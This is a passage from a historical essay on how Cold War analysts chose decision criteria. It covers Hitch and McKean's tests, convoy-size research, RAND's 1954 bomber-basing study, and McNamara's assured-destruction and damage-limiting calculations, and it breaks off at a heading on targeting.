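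An analyst can rule that out by requiring the ships to sail. The test then favors extremely dense screens. Hitch allowed that dense screens might be right, but a navy has a limited number of escorts, so denser screens mean fewer of them. If a navy had sixty escorts and ten convoys of fifty ships, putting all sixty around one convoy might let almost no attackers through, but the other 450 ships would wait in port. The analyst could add another rule, perhaps a minimum number of convoys a month, but the screen's purpose, getting war shipping across the Atlantic, would still have entered the problem only as a series of corrections.

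Hitch concluded that analysts should beware of criteria that they have to hedge repeatedly with constraints to prevent absurd results. This is good advice, but it needs some care, because he and McKean recommended a fixed budget, which is also a constraint. The analyst adopts a fixed budget at the start, for a known reason, but adds the constraints on the screen later, each in response to an absurd answer. Those later constraints can only rule out absurdities that somebody has noticed. An answer that keeps the fleet in harbor is easy to notice, but a screen that is 20 per cent too dense would look reasonable, so nobody would think of adding a constraint against it.

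Convoy size raises the same difficulty, and Kahn and Mann counted it among the typical wartime problems with a definite objective. *Coastal Commands Operational Research* (2019), a blog post on the British work, describes the dispute. Small convoys could travel faster and might be harder for U-boats to find, while large ones could bring more warships against an attacker. The staff of Patrick Blackett, the physicist who led the Admiralty's analysts, found that losses depended largely on the number of escorts present, not on the size of the convoy. If an attack sinks four ships whether the convoy has 40 or 80, the smaller convoy loses 10 per cent and the larger 5 per cent. The larger convoy can also have more escorts. Blackett's staff therefore favored a few large convoys.

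That is clearly right if the test is ships lost. But large convoys were generally slower and put more strain on the ports, as *OR in the Atlantic* points out, and both reduce the cargo a fleet can carry. The purpose of the convoys was to deliver cargo, and it mattered a great deal. Blackett wrote after the war that by November 1942 the Allies feared U-boats might leave them with too little shipping to invade Europe in 1943 or even 1944, though Watts thinks the fear was exaggerated.

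An invented case shows how the two tests can disagree. A fleet has 1,000 ships and no replacements. In small convoys, each ship makes one trip a month, and U-boats sink 4 per cent of the ships on each trip. In large convoys, a trip takes 10 per cent longer, but U-boats sink 2 per cent. If unfinished trips count in proportion to the distance covered, the small convoys deliver about 2,770 cargoes in the first three months and the large ones about 2,620. After eleven months, the large convoys have delivered more in total, about 8,960 cargoes to 8,680, because more of their ships are still afloat.

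A planner would choose large convoys at once if he counted ships lost, but would first need to know the date of the invasion if he counted cargo. Blackett's staff therefore needed to know how much slower the large convoys were, which they could not learn by counting sunken ships. They may still have been right, since with the real losses and delays the large convoys may well have been better by both measures.

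### Criteria that pass the tests

Hitch and McKean's list is good at catching errors. It rules out targets per dollar because of scale, penetrations of a screen because they are inconsistent with the higher aim, and letters per typist because of cost. In 1956 Hitch wrote that analysts did not know how to choose the best criteria but could often "distinguish the good from the very bad." He and McKean repeated the point in 1960, writing that there is no all-purpose criterion because the right test depends on the available alternatives, what the decision-maker must take as given, and what can be measured.

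More than one criterion can avoid every error on the list. In the invented convoy case, "most cargo delivered in three months" and "most cargo delivered in eleven months" both fix the scale, count the delays and serve the flow of shipping, but they lead to different choices of convoy. The list doesn't show which criterion is better, because that depends on the date of the invasion and on how much early cargo is worth compared with late cargo. Watts notes that the 1960 book has an appendix of mathematical methods for getting the most from limited defense resources, and that all of them assume someone has already solved the criterion problem.

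Checking a criterion against a higher-level objective helps only up to a point. Hitch (1960), in *On the Choice of Objectives in Systems Studies*, saw no essential difference between means and ends. Stopping submarines is a means to moving cargo, which is a means to invading Europe, which is a means to winning the war. An analyst can check each test against the one above it, but that one is a stand-in too, and nobody has the social utility function at the top. Hitch answered that the analyst need not go all the way up, because one can recognize the general features of the whole problem without solving it. For example, an analyst needs no theory of national welfare to see that ships in harbor deliver nothing. Those general features are enough to catch gross errors, but not to settle close choices like the one between three months and eleven.

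Hitch was scathing about the usual ways around this. Some analysts let the customer choose the criterion, which he called "authorititis". Others fell into "mechanitis": they listed every measure they could think of, had machines optimize for each, and then took something like a majority vote. He compared this to a misplaced faith in democracy, with all criteria treated as equal. Trying several criteria is still a useful check, but a vote count favors whichever measure has the most near-duplicates on the list. Hitch also wrote that he found it hard to think of studies whose conclusions were not extremely sensitive to the choice of criterion. If he was right, trying several criteria will usually produce conflicting results.

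RAND tried to teach its customers to spot these faults. It gave Air Force audiences a one-week course in systems analysis, in which McKean lectured on criteria and the economist Malcolm Hoag on costs. The 1964 volume grew out of this course. Kahn and Mann wrote a companion piece, "Ten Common Pitfalls", which they said began as a "diatribe" against common practices. They credited two RAND colleagues, Albert Wohlstetter and Andrew Marshall, as co-authors in a creative sense. Before circulating it more widely, they softened the tone and removed the classified and personal examples, which they regretted. Another colleague, Harvey Lynn, wrote a satire of the piece called "Nine Helpful Hints", which they liked so much that they planned to print it in the same book.

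Some of the RAND economists doubted that better teaching would be enough. In *A Proper Role of Systems Analysis*, Alchian and Kessel (1954) warned that systems analyses might do more harm than good in decisions about aircraft unless the Air Force changed the environment in which it used them. Hitch and McKean mostly treated a wrong criterion as an honest mistake. Kahn and Wiener later put overly narrow criteria first in *Ways To Go Wrong*, a separate list of ten ways in which societies get results they don't want. They explained that decision-makers may be parochial, partisan or self-interested, as well as merely unused to new considerations. A department that favors a test because it does well on it will not welcome criticism that the test ignores spillovers.

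The choice among good criteria stops mattering when one option comes close to being best by all of them. Hitch pointed to this situation in his discussion of the escort screen. Escorts hunt submarines as well as keeping them out, so a formation has both offensive and defensive value. Hitch thought it a mistake to find the best formation for each purpose and then somehow combine them. He thought the analyst should either find a common measure for the two values or look for a formation close to best at both, which might well be one that was not on the original list.

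Other RAND work of the period took the same idea further. *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design*, a RAND outline, treats the analyst's job as designing systems more than judging them, partly because a very strong system is easier to evaluate than a set of middling ones. *Defense Decisions* (1961) concedes that the best possible system is hard even to define, but argues that analysts have sometimes been able to design systems that dominate those already in the program, because technology was changing quickly and bureaucracies were slow. If a new design beats the existing plan on cost, safety and damage to the enemy, nobody needs to decide how much each is worth. This works only when the existing program is weak enough to beat on every count and an analyst can devise the alternative.

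## The 1954 study of bomber bases

*Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (R-266), a RAND study by Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954), recommended that the Air Force's bombers operate from the United States in wartime and land overseas only to refuel. Quade used the study as a case history in *Analysis for Military Decisions* (1964). According to Quade, whose account Watts follows, the recommendation made Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Air Force's nuclear bomber force, more secure and saved about $1 billion in planned construction. R-266 deserves much of its reputation, but its criterion was closer to the one that failed in the 1950 bomber study than Watts suggests. He contrasts the two studies and treats R-266 as a case in which RAND chose the right criterion.

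### A question about construction

By the time Albert Wohlstetter began work in May 1951, Congress had authorized $3.5 billion for air bases in fiscal 1952, including $1.5 billion for SAC's overseas bases. Harold Maddux, an officer in the Air Staff's base division, asked RAND where to build them, given terrain, climate and similar factors. Wohlstetter, then a consultant, found the question so mechanical that he nearly turned it down. He changed his mind when he realized that overseas bases would become easier to destroy as Soviet forces grew. The Air Force therefore needed to know where to keep its bombers in a war and how to operate them before it could decide where to build.

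Maddux had written that planners should first look at bases "from a purely military point of view" and consider costs later. He seems to have meant what Wohlstetter's team called locality costs, which depend on a site's weather, terrain and builders. Construction in the Arctic, for example, could cost five times as much as elsewhere. But the team concentrated on location costs, which depend on how far a base is from its targets, the best points for entering Soviet air defenses, its supplies in the United States, and the bases from which the Soviet Union could attack it. Moving a base forward shortens the flight to the target but brings the base within reach of more Soviet bombers.

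The force planned for 1956 consisted mainly of about 1,600 B-47 jets, including reconnaissance versions. A B-47 could fly 1,750 nautical miles to a target and return without refueling. In peacetime most would stay on some 30 American bases. When war came, nearly all would move overseas and fight from there. Wohlstetter and colleagues thought this plan suited a period when the Soviet Union had few atomic bombs.

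Even the layout of the bases reflected that period. Under Air Force rules, planners put buildings close together to save on roads and utilities. As a result, the buildings generally stood near the best aiming point for a bomb attack on the parked aircraft. The planners had met a sensible local criterion, but nobody had revised it for an enemy with atomic weapons.

### Four ways to base a B-47

The team compared four schemes. In the first two, the bombers moved overseas in wartime, either to advanced bases near the Soviet Union or to intermediate bases farther back. In the other two, they returned to the United States after each strike and extended their range by refueling, either in the air from tankers or on the ground at overseas bases.

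Air refueling was very expensive because each extra tanker added less range than the one before. A B-47 system with tankers and a radius of 3,600 nautical miles cost three times as much as one limited to the bomber's unrefueled radius of 1,750 miles. At 4,200 miles it cost five times as much, and at 5,200 miles ten times. The American bases were between 3,300 and more than 6,000 miles from their targets, so even operating from the closest base would have cost roughly three times as much as the unrefueled system.

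Refueling on the ground was much cheaper than refueling in the air. An overseas refueling base with fast fueling equipment added about 15 per cent to the three-year cost of a B-47 wing, not counting the cost of defending the base or the damage expected there. Operating a wing from an overseas base added more than 50 per cent to its peacetime cost. Ground refueling saved money because fuel, which is cheap and heavy, could be shipped by slow freighter before the war instead of flown out during it.

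The bombers were also safer. They would spend only two or three hours on the ground at a refueling base near the Soviet Union, and there would be many more bases than the traffic needed, so a Soviet attack would probably hit empty runways. Intermediate bases were little safer than advanced ones. They lay outside the American radar network, which left too little warning to fly the bombers away, and their greater distance mainly reduced the number of raids the Soviets could mount. Fewer raids would greatly reduce the damage from ordinary explosives, but one atomic raid is enough to destroy parked aircraft.

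For each scheme, the team calculated the cost of destroying the same targets under two sizes of Soviet attack on the scheme's bases. The smaller attack used 200 bombers and 30 bombs of 100 kilotons each, and the larger used 400 bombers and 120 bombs of the same size.

| Scheme | Cost rank, smaller attack | Cost rank, larger attack |
|---|---|---|
| United States, ground refueling | 1 (cheapest) | 1 |
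| Advanced overseas bases | 2 | about level for 2 |
| United States, air refueling | 3 | about level for 2 |
| Intermediate overseas bases | 4 | 4 |

The Air Staff appointed a group to appraise the study and then adopted the winning scheme as policy.

### Which criterion did the work

Watts says the fundamental criterion became whether enough bombers would survive a surprise atomic attack to strike back. Andrew Marshall, who had commented on a draft of R-266, was still adamant about this when Watts telephoned him in 2016.

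If all that matters is a short flight to the target, advanced bases are best and American bases worst. That order reverses if the aim is to keep bombers from being destroyed on the ground, provided the American bases have warning. The team estimated that 120 Soviet bombs could destroy 75 to 85 per cent of the medium bombers if the American bases had inadequate warning, but less than 20 per cent if the crews had time to fly them away. Out of 1,600 aircraft, at most 400 would survive in the first case and more than 1,280 in the second.

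Survival alone does not lead to the recommendation. Air refueling from the United States was probably the safest of the four schemes, because the bombers did not need to land overseas. The team rejected it because the tankers cost so much that too little striking power was left. The schemes also differed little in their vulnerability to a surprise attack at the start of a war, since all of them kept most of the bombers in the United States until then. Better radar and faster evacuation would help every scheme. The large differences appeared later, once the bombers in the overseas schemes had moved forward and the Soviets could bomb them there repeatedly.

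Wohlstetter and colleagues stated their criterion as the least cost of destroying most of a fixed set of Soviet industrial targets in the first two months of war, while the Soviets attacked SAC's bases. Tankers, base defenses, and bombers lost on the ground all raised the cost of a scheme.

Wohlstetter explained the choice in a lecture that RAND published as *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design*. He described "maximum number of bombers surviving" as a useful intermediate criterion for comparing similar systems, but a bad final one. An air force could score well on this criterion by dismantling its bombers and burying them under concrete in the Antarctic, where they would survive but pose no threat to the enemy. He thought some real proposals for dispersal and shelter had a milder form of the same fault.

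Paxson's first test in 1950 had also compared damage to Soviet industry with cost. The two studies therefore differed less in what they maximized than in the events they considered. Wohlstetter's team considered a campaign of many strikes, allowed for enemy attacks on the bombers' bases, and included a plan to use overseas bases without stationing bombers there. The team's main discovery was the importance of survival, which it counted as a cost in the comparison. The criterion thus moved from the cost of building bases to the cost of doing SAC's job under attack.

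### Changing the test

The recommendation held up well under other criteria. When the team fixed the budget instead of the list of targets, ground refueling had a larger advantage. Soviet defenses could handle only so many bombers at a time, so additional bombers were especially effective once a raid was large enough to overwhelm the defenses. Ground refueling left more money for bombers because it required little spending on tankers, supplies and base defenses.

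Counting strikes per month was more likely to favor the overseas bases. Wohlstetter and Rowen (1952), in *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location*, considered that a force overseas might mount more than two and a half times as many strikes in a given period as the same force flying from the United States. The Air Force gave great weight to speed. R-266 assumed that each overseas bomber could strike twice as often, and still found that, for the same money, bombers flying from the United States with ground refueling destroyed targets faster. Other things being equal, this implies that the overseas scheme had fewer than half as many effective bombers. The team attributed this to the scheme's heavy spending on supplies, defenses and aircraft that never got off the ground.

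Both results depended on guesses about the Soviet Union, some of them very rough. Competent analysts disagreed by a factor of ten about how many bombers Soviet defenses would shoot down. The team looked for differences large enough to hold under any likely estimate, rather than for a precise optimum. In one comparison, air refueling cost 3.2 times as much as ground refueling. All four schemes used the same bombers, so a general error about Soviet air defenses would affect them all. That margin would mean little if a tenfold error could affect only some of the schemes.

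They also asked what would happen if SAC prepared for one level of Soviet strength and met a higher one. Ground refueling lost less of its effectiveness than the alternatives. This test is closer to the situation of a real air force than one that varies the size of the attack and assumes each scheme was prepared for it in advance.

Overseas bases did have an advantage against one kind of target. If SAC had to slow a Soviet advance into Western Europe, bombers based nearby could adjust more easily to rapidly changing needs. This exception is awkward because American planners in 1951 were most concerned about an invasion of Western Europe. The team replied that the Air Force could convert some refueling bases into operating bases if this happened. That is a good argument for a flexible scheme, but the team did not test it in the main calculations.

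### What the team took as given

Wohlstetter took the bombers planned for 1956 to 1961 as given, since the Air Force was unlikely to buy a theoretically ideal force. This made his comparison cleaner than Paxson's, which had tried to choose bombs and aircraft together.

The choice of targets was a more serious problem. Most of the calculations used 100 aiming points in Soviet industry, taken from a list that RAND had prepared for an earlier study and that had no official Air Force status. Wohlstetter and colleagues said they had not tried to work out what destroying these targets would accomplish in different kinds of war. A separate RAND group was studying which targets to choose. The base team sent that group a list of current and planned bases and warned, in RAND's *A Little Answer and Some Big Questions for the Target Systems Analysis* (1952), that the value of a base system depended partly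 on where the targets were. The team therefore revised the question about bases but did not reconsider the purpose of the bombing.

The calculations did not include deterrence either. The team wrote that preparing to deter a war was not necessarily the same as preparing to win one, and cited Pearl Harbor, where the positioning of American forces had invited attack. In his lecture Wohlstetter admitted that analysts usually made "a bow in the direction of deterrence" in their prefaces and then measured something else. In an example he invented, a force based overseas destroys three-quarters of the Soviet bombers if it strikes first. If the Soviets strike first, it loses three-quarters of its own aircraft and barely retaliates. A force based in the United States that relies on air refueling does moderately well either way. The overseas force looks better in a war that America starts, but the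 force based in the United States is the better deterrent.

R-266 got this right, because it required the bombers in each scheme to fight while under attack. But it assumed that a force able to destroy Soviet industry in those conditions would also deter an attack, and its calculations could not show how much destruction was enough for that.

The recommended defenses also had a short useful life. In *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) warned that the measures planned or recommended for the 1950s would be "entirely ineffective" against a ballistic missile that arrived with essentially no warning. Flying bombers away in time had been central to protecting the American bases. Wohlstetter and Hoffman thought the Soviet Union might have such a missile by the end of the decade. They deserve credit for seeing the problem so early, although R-266 was supposed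 to cover the years to 1961.

### How much credit the study deserves

Much of the praise comes from people close to the work. Wohlstetter thanked Quade for advice on method and Marshall for comments, and Watts later served on Marshall's staff at the Pentagon. Their testimony is valuable, but they were unlikely to judge the study harshly.

It is also unclear what the Air Force would have done without RAND. It already planned to fly its heavy bombers from the United States and use overseas bases mainly as stopping points, much as the team recommended for the B-47. By early 1954 it had begun to plan the same for some B-47 wings. The Air Force may have made this change on its own, but it could equally have been responding to the study. RAND had finished the work in 1953, after the chief of staff asked for faster results, and the team had given 92 briefings along the way. The $1 billion saving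 is uncertain for the same reason. The figure covers planned overseas construction, and some of the saving may have come from changes the Air Force would have made anyway.

The main outside objection concerned the other uses of overseas bases. General Dale O. Smith defended the bases after Wohlstetter published a later article on deterrence. In his reply, *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases* (Air & Space Forces Magazine), Wohlstetter called the bases "indispensable" and said that he had dealt at length with only one of their functions, supporting the deterrent force. R-266 has the same limit. A base can also reassure an ally or support nearby troops, and a calculation of targets destroyed does not count these spillovers.

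### Whether anyone can teach it

Wohlstetter accepted that an analyst's first criterion might be wrong and need revision as he came to understand the problem. Marshall called this Wohlstetter's "crucial invention." It is good advice, but revision does not always improve an analysis. Paxson also changed his question, and made it narrower. An analyst can also keep revising a criterion until the option he prefers wins. The best protection is to also report how the options rank under the earlier criteria, as R-266 largely did.

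Part of Wohlstetter's method can be taught. He told Air Force audiences that "one man's means is another man's objective," and that they should ask what each requirement was for and what it cost. For example, the rule for placing buildings close together saves money on plumbing but makes the base easier to destroy. He also offered a few principles for inventing better systems, such as exploiting the difference between peace and war, which is how ground refueling saves money.

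He did not claim that this was enough. "No rules will guarantee a fruitful system design," he said, and he compared skill with models to good handwriting, which helps a novelist but does not produce a novel. R-266 supports his view, because a less persistent consultant might have delivered only a list of building sites. RAND's managers were reluctant to staff another large study, so Wohlstetter had to persuade an aeronautical engineer, Robert Lutz, and two economists, Henry Rowen and Fred Hoffman, to join him.

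The working conditions also mattered, and an organization can copy those more easily than it can find another analyst like Wohlstetter. Paxson's team worked to a deadline, while Wohlstetter's had about two years, a mix of skills, and a client that kept listening after the team changed the question it had been asked to answer.

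## Assured destruction as a test of how many nuclear weapons to buy

The 1954 study of bomber bases left open how much destruction would deter an attack. Robert McNamara had to set a figure, because the Air Force and Navy were asking him for missiles and each budget had to state how many the country would buy. Nobody can measure deterrence directly. If the Soviet Union does not attack, American missiles may have stopped it, or it may never have meant to attack. Nobody can test whether half as many missiles would have had the same result.

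McNamara's staff replaced deterrence with a criterion they could calculate, assured destruction, which is the ability to inflict a stated level of damage on an attacker after absorbing a first strike. They stated the damage as the shares of the Soviet population killed and Soviet industry destroyed. To apply the test, an analyst first calculates how many warheads would arrive. If the planned force has *N* missiles with one warhead each, and a fraction *s* survive a Soviet first strike, a fraction *r* of those work, and a fraction *p* of those get through Soviet defenses, then *N* × *s* × *r* × *p* warheads arrive. A damage table converts that number into deaths and lost industry.

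Suppose that half the missiles survive, 80 per cent of those work and 80 per cent of those get through. A thousand missiles then deliver 320 warheads, and a country that needs to deliver 200 must buy 625 missiles. If only a quarter survive, it must buy 1,250. A planner can therefore double the required force by halving the assumed survival rate, without changing the number of warheads that must be delivered.

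This is Hitch and McKean's method of fixing the effect and minimizing the cost, so McNamara still had to choose the effect.

### How the percentages changed

An early version of the assured destruction test had no percentages. According to The President and the Bomb's *Comments on Department of Defense Draft Memorandum* (1963), a White House critique of an August 1963 Pentagon draft, the force had to be able to destroy a "sufficient fraction" of Soviet industry and population to rule out a deliberate first strike. This was circular, because a fraction was sufficient if it deterred a strike, and nobody could measure whether it would.

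McNamara soon attached numbers to the test. The budget director, Kermit Gordon, quoted them from McNamara's draft of 13 November 1963 in his *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*. The numbers had changed a year later in McNamara's *Intolerable Punishment to Any Industrialized Nation* (1964), a memorandum to Johnson dated 3 December, and had changed again by the time Alain Enthoven and his colleague K. Wayne Smith described the test in their book *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the book, McNamara gave Congress the book's figures in his annual posture statements, including the one of January 1968.

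| Date | Soviet population killed | Soviet industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| November 1963 | 30% (68 million) | 50% |
| December 1964 | about 25% (55 million) | more than two-thirds |
| January 1968 | 20–25% | 50% |

The 1963 version also required the destruction of 150 cities and of the Soviet government and military controls.

In the National Security Archive's published text of the December 1964 memorandum, McNamara wrote that the question of how much destruction was needed "cannot be answered precisely". He thought it reasonable to assume that losses on this scale would end the Soviet Union as a national society, which any industrialized nation would find intolerable. This is a sensible argument about what a society can survive, but it does little to show what Soviet leaders would risk in a crisis. Enthoven and Smith called the later figures a "judgment reached by the Secretary of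 Defense" that the President, Congress and apparently the public had accepted.

### What each extra megaton bought

Enthoven and Smith supported that judgment with a damage table. The State Department note gives these figures from the table, and the gains are the differences between them.

| One-megaton warheads delivered | Soviet population killed | Gain | Soviet industry destroyed | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
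| 100 | 15% (37 million) | 15 points | 59% | 59 points |
| 200 | 21% (about 52 million) | 6 points | 72% | 13 points |

The second hundred warheads would kill fewer than half as many people as the first hundred and destroy less than a quarter as much industry. Enthoven and Smith argued that beyond this level, returns diminished sharply relative to cost.

The table also shows that the population requirement determined how many warheads were needed. A hundred warheads easily meet the 1968 requirement for industry but fall short on deaths, while 200 meet both. McNamara could have raised the industrial requirement from 50 to 70 per cent and still needed no more than 200 warheads.

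The Department of Defense's *A Summary Study of Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1964), directed by Glenn Kent, an Air Force general in the Pentagon's research office, gives a longer curve. The first two columns below come from the study. The other two show how many more megatons each step takes and how many percentage points each doubling adds between one row and the next.

| Soviet population killed | Megatons delivered on cities | Extra megatons | Points per doubling |
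|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 50 | – |
| 20% | 325 | 275 | 3.7 |
| 30% | 790 | 465 | 7.8 |
| 40% | 1,625 | 835 | 9.6 |
| 50% | about 5,500 | about 3,875 | 5.7 |

These requirements are higher than Enthoven and Smith's, probably because Kent's team assumed that the whole Soviet population had fallout shelters. Each added megaton would kill fewer people than the last, but each doubling of megatonnage would add more deaths than the previous doubling until about 1,600 megatons, when deaths would be well past the 20 to 25 per cent of the population that McNamara settled on. The population curve therefore has no bend at McNamara's level that would give a reason to stop there. The curve for industry does flatten early. Kent's team estimated that half of Soviet industry would be destroyed by the time 10 per cent of the population was dead.

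The curves flatten because the first warheads go to Moscow and other large cities, and the later ones to small towns. Their shape depends on where people live and work, so it isn't evidence of how much damage would deter Soviet leaders. If the same population lived in towns of equal size, each warhead would kill about the same number of people and the curve would hardly flatten, but Soviet leaders would presumably be no harder to deter.

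Kent's team forecast that by 1970 more than half of all Americans would live in 53 metropolitan areas, while 500 Soviet cities would hold less than 40 per cent of the Soviet population. A Soviet analyst who used the same rule would therefore reach diminishing returns later, and might conclude that deterring Americans requires threatening a larger share of their population.

Diminishing returns are still a good reason to stop buying somewhere. If nobody knows what level of damage deters, it makes sense to hesitate to pay more and more for each additional point of damage. But to decide where to stop, someone has to say what another point is worth, just as someone had to value a destroyed target in McKean's example of the two bombing systems.

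### Kent's study of limiting damage

McNamara also wanted to know how many Americans he could save if deterrence failed. The Pentagon called the goal of saving them damage limiting. According to Kent (2008), in *Thinking About America's Defense*, a group working for Enthoven had a list of 18 nuclear issues to examine, and Kent suggested combining several of them into one study of limiting damage. The group's leader said he had no time, and Kent's boss, Harold Brown, told Kent to do the study himself.

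His team produced a first paper, the Department of Defense's *Damage Limiting* (1964), in January. McNamara then had each service and the Office of Civil Defense do their own studies, which Kent's team combined in September.

The team compared fallout shelters, missile defense, bomber defense, antisubmarine forces, and strikes on Soviet missiles before launch. For each, it calculated the cost of cancelling the effect of one more kilopound (a thousand pounds) of Soviet missile payload. With missile defense, this cost $9.5 million if 70 per cent of Americans were to survive, $20 million at 80 per cent, and $67 million at 90 per cent. The team shifted money toward the cheapest method until the last dollar spent on each bought the same protection. It also assumed that the Soviets could see the defenses and would attack wherever they could kill the most people, because a fixed attack would have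 made the defenses look better than they were.

In Kent's main example, the Soviets spend $37 billion on their attacking forces. The United States needs about $28 billion for 70 per cent of its population to survive:

- $12.8 billion for missile defense
- about $6 billion for strikes on Soviet forces
- $5.2 billion for fallout shelters
- about $3 billion for bomber defense
- about $1 billion for antisubmarine forces

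The team summed up the contest as a ratio, the dollars America must spend on defense for each dollar the Soviets spend on attack. Kent gave different ratios in his three accounts.

| Source | At about 70% surviving | At a higher level |
|---|---|---|
| January 1964 paper | 1.9 to 2.6 | 3.3 to 4.3 (75% surviving) |
| September 1964 study | 0.75 to 1.5 | 1.2 to 2.2 (85% surviving) |
| Kent's memoir, revised figures | about 2 | probably 6 (90% surviving) |

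The September figures are the most favorable to the defense. The team concluded in that study that the United States could "maintain a significant potential to limit damage" at reasonable cost. Kent wrote in his memoir that the published figures understated the American disadvantage because they relied on the official ruble-dollar exchange rate, and that McNamara saw corrected figures.

This explanation is hard to accept. The September Department of Defense study priced Soviet weapons in dollars, as if American manufacturers had built them. It contains ratios of 2.0 and 5.9, but they describe what the Soviet Union would have to spend to protect 60 and 80 per cent of its own people. Kent had misplaced many of his graphs by the time he wrote and may have confused the two cases. He may instead have been remembering the January paper.

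The main September figures also assumed that the United States struck first, while the Soviet missiles were still in their silos. If the Soviets struck first at American cities, some 29 million fewer people would survive, about 14 per cent of the population. Enthoven had objected to buying missiles to attack silos because American policy was not to strike first, so most of the silos would be empty when the warheads arrived.

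According to Kent, McNamara said that this was a race the United States probably would not win and should avoid. He also said critics would point out that 70 per cent surviving meant more than 60 million dead. He wanted instead to negotiate a treaty with the Soviet Union to limit nationwide defenses. The expected deaths would have been a reason to avoid the race even if defense cost less than attack, because McNamara would still have had to justify a program that would leave 60 million Americans dead even if it worked as planned.

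Kent overstates the change when he says that damage limiting then disappeared as an objective from McNamara's memorandum on strategic forces of 3 December 1964. McNamara wrote there that once the country had assured destruction, any further increase in offensive forces had to be justified by how far it limited damage to the United States. Damage limiting was still a reason to buy weapons, but a difficult one to use after Kent's study.

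### The values inside the calculations

In the January Department of Defense paper, Kent's team called the total budget for limiting damage "a matter of judgment" and its division among the various defenses a technical problem. But the division also required judgment. Beyond the basic fallout program, blast shelters and missile defense saved about the same number of lives per dollar, and the team chose missile defense because it also saved factories. Civil defense contractors kept challenging that decision, with some justification if only lives counted.

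Assured destruction raises an uncomfortable question about whose deaths count, because Soviet civilian deaths raise a force's score and sparing lives adds nothing to it. A force that could threaten only Soviet military bases would score close to zero, although Wohlstetter and Rowen had argued in 1959 that threatening Soviet military power could help to deter an attack. Critics of strategic analysis such as Philip Green and Anatol Rapoport objected more broadly to this way of reasoning.

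The test leaves out America's allies. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Summary of Population Fatalities from Nuclear War in 1966* (1962) estimated that a Soviet first strike without warning on military and urban targets would start a war that killed 75 million Americans, 115 million West Europeans and 65 million Soviet citizens. When the Pentagon ordered the damage-limiting studies in March 1964, it asked about damage to the United States "and our Allies", but Kent's team reported survivors only for the two superpowers.

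The damage table also left out deaths that would come after the attack. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a later study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, warned that if the Soviet economy failed to recover, as many people could die afterward as in the attack itself. A force that kills 25 per cent of the population in the table might therefore eventually kill half. Counting those later deaths would have let McNamara meet the same percentage with fewer warheads.

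Before McNamara took office, analysts at RAND were already disputing how much damage was unacceptable. Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959), in *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, wrote that the damage needed to deter was "not a precise hard number". They thought 150 million Soviet dead would be more than enough and 10 million definitely too few, since the country had lost more than twice that many in the Second World War and recovered. The level McNamara chose, around 50 or 60 million, falls within that wide range.

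They also argued that deterrence depends on comparative risks. A Soviet leader who expects to be attacked anyway might accept losses that he would never risk if he expected peace. If so, no single percentage is right for both situations. Brookings' *How Much Was Enough* lists numbers that other officials proposed: Admiral Arleigh Burke's 232 warheads in 1957, General Maxwell Taylor's "few hundred" missiles in 1960, and McNamara's 400 equivalent megatons in 1964.

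Fallout shelters seem to have been a cheap way to save American lives. Kent's team estimated that $5.2 billion of shelters would save 40 to 60 million people across a wide range of attacks, or roughly $90 to $130 per person if war came. If the chance of such a war during the shelters' lifetime was one in a hundred, the cost per expected life saved was still only about $9,000 to $13,000. Yet Kent wrote of the measures he had studied that "none of the concepts were implemented."

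There may have been good reasons to reject the shelters. People might not have reached them in time, or might have had little to live on when they came out, and some officials may have feared that preparing for a war would make it more likely. The cost per life saved does not account for such fears, so anyone who rejected the shelters because of them was relying on his own judgment rather than the calculation.

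### A ceiling on purchases

The best defense of assured destruction is that McNamara used it to limit what the services could buy, and that nobody intended it as a plan for fighting a war. The services wanted more. In January 1964, for example, General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff, argued for a new manned bomber in a memorandum printed in *Foreign Relations, 1964-1968, Volume X, National Security Policy*.

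Kent's study shows how the test could help resist a request for new bombers. Replacing 315 old B-52s with 230 new bombers would raise the cost of the American force from $14.4 billion to $19.7 billion, but the force would still deliver the equivalent of 2,700 kilopounds to the Soviet defenses. Spending the extra $5.3 billion on missiles instead would add 750 to 900 kilopounds. The comparison favored the B-52 partly because the country had already paid for it, but leaving out money already spent is the correct way to count its cost.

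Formally, assured destruction set only a minimum for the nuclear force. McNamara described it in December 1964 as a first objective "to be met in full". It became a maximum only in combination with Kent's finding that limiting damage was poor value for money. If damage limiting had been cheap, the services could have met the test and then asked for thousands more missiles to save American lives.

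The ceiling on forces was also high. In his 1967 speech *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara counted 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground silos, 656 missile launchers on Polaris submarines and about 600 bombers. According to a Pentagon synopsis of his views, *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War*, he thought these forces "far more than adequate" even after a surprise attack. Kent's team projected that 41 submarines with an improved missile could by themselves deliver 1,200 kilopounds, or about 1,600 one-megaton warheads at the study's average weight. These would kill roughly 40 per cent of the Soviet population if the cities had no missile defenses.

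The number of missiles did not follow the percentages closely either. On Kent's curve, the 1963 requirement of 30 per cent takes 790 megatons and 20 per cent takes 325, but the planned Minuteman force fell only from 1,200 to 1,000 over the same period. In December 1963 Gordon had used McNamara's own analysis, with the stricter 30 per cent requirement, to question buying more than 950.

The White House had already noticed that the Pentagon seemed to settle on its force figures before the reasons for them. In October 1963 Carl Kaysen of the national security staff sent his chief, McGeorge Bundy, comments on the Pentagon's draft, which is listed in the State Department's *October 1963*. In the covering note, as published by the State Department, Kaysen predicted that Enthoven would "change the rationale of the DOD figures without changing the figures." He may have been unfair to Enthoven, since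 a planner can have good reasons to keep a margin for Soviet surprises. But the force stayed about the same size while the requirement fell by more than half, so the test cannot have determined the force's size.

In his *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* on forces for 1968 to 1972, McNamara recommended keeping Minuteman at 1,000 missiles. He also recommended fitting 400 of them, and the new Poseidon submarine missiles, with several warheads each, which could be aimed at different targets. The number of warheads could therefore keep rising even if the number of missiles stayed fixed.

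### How planners chose the targets

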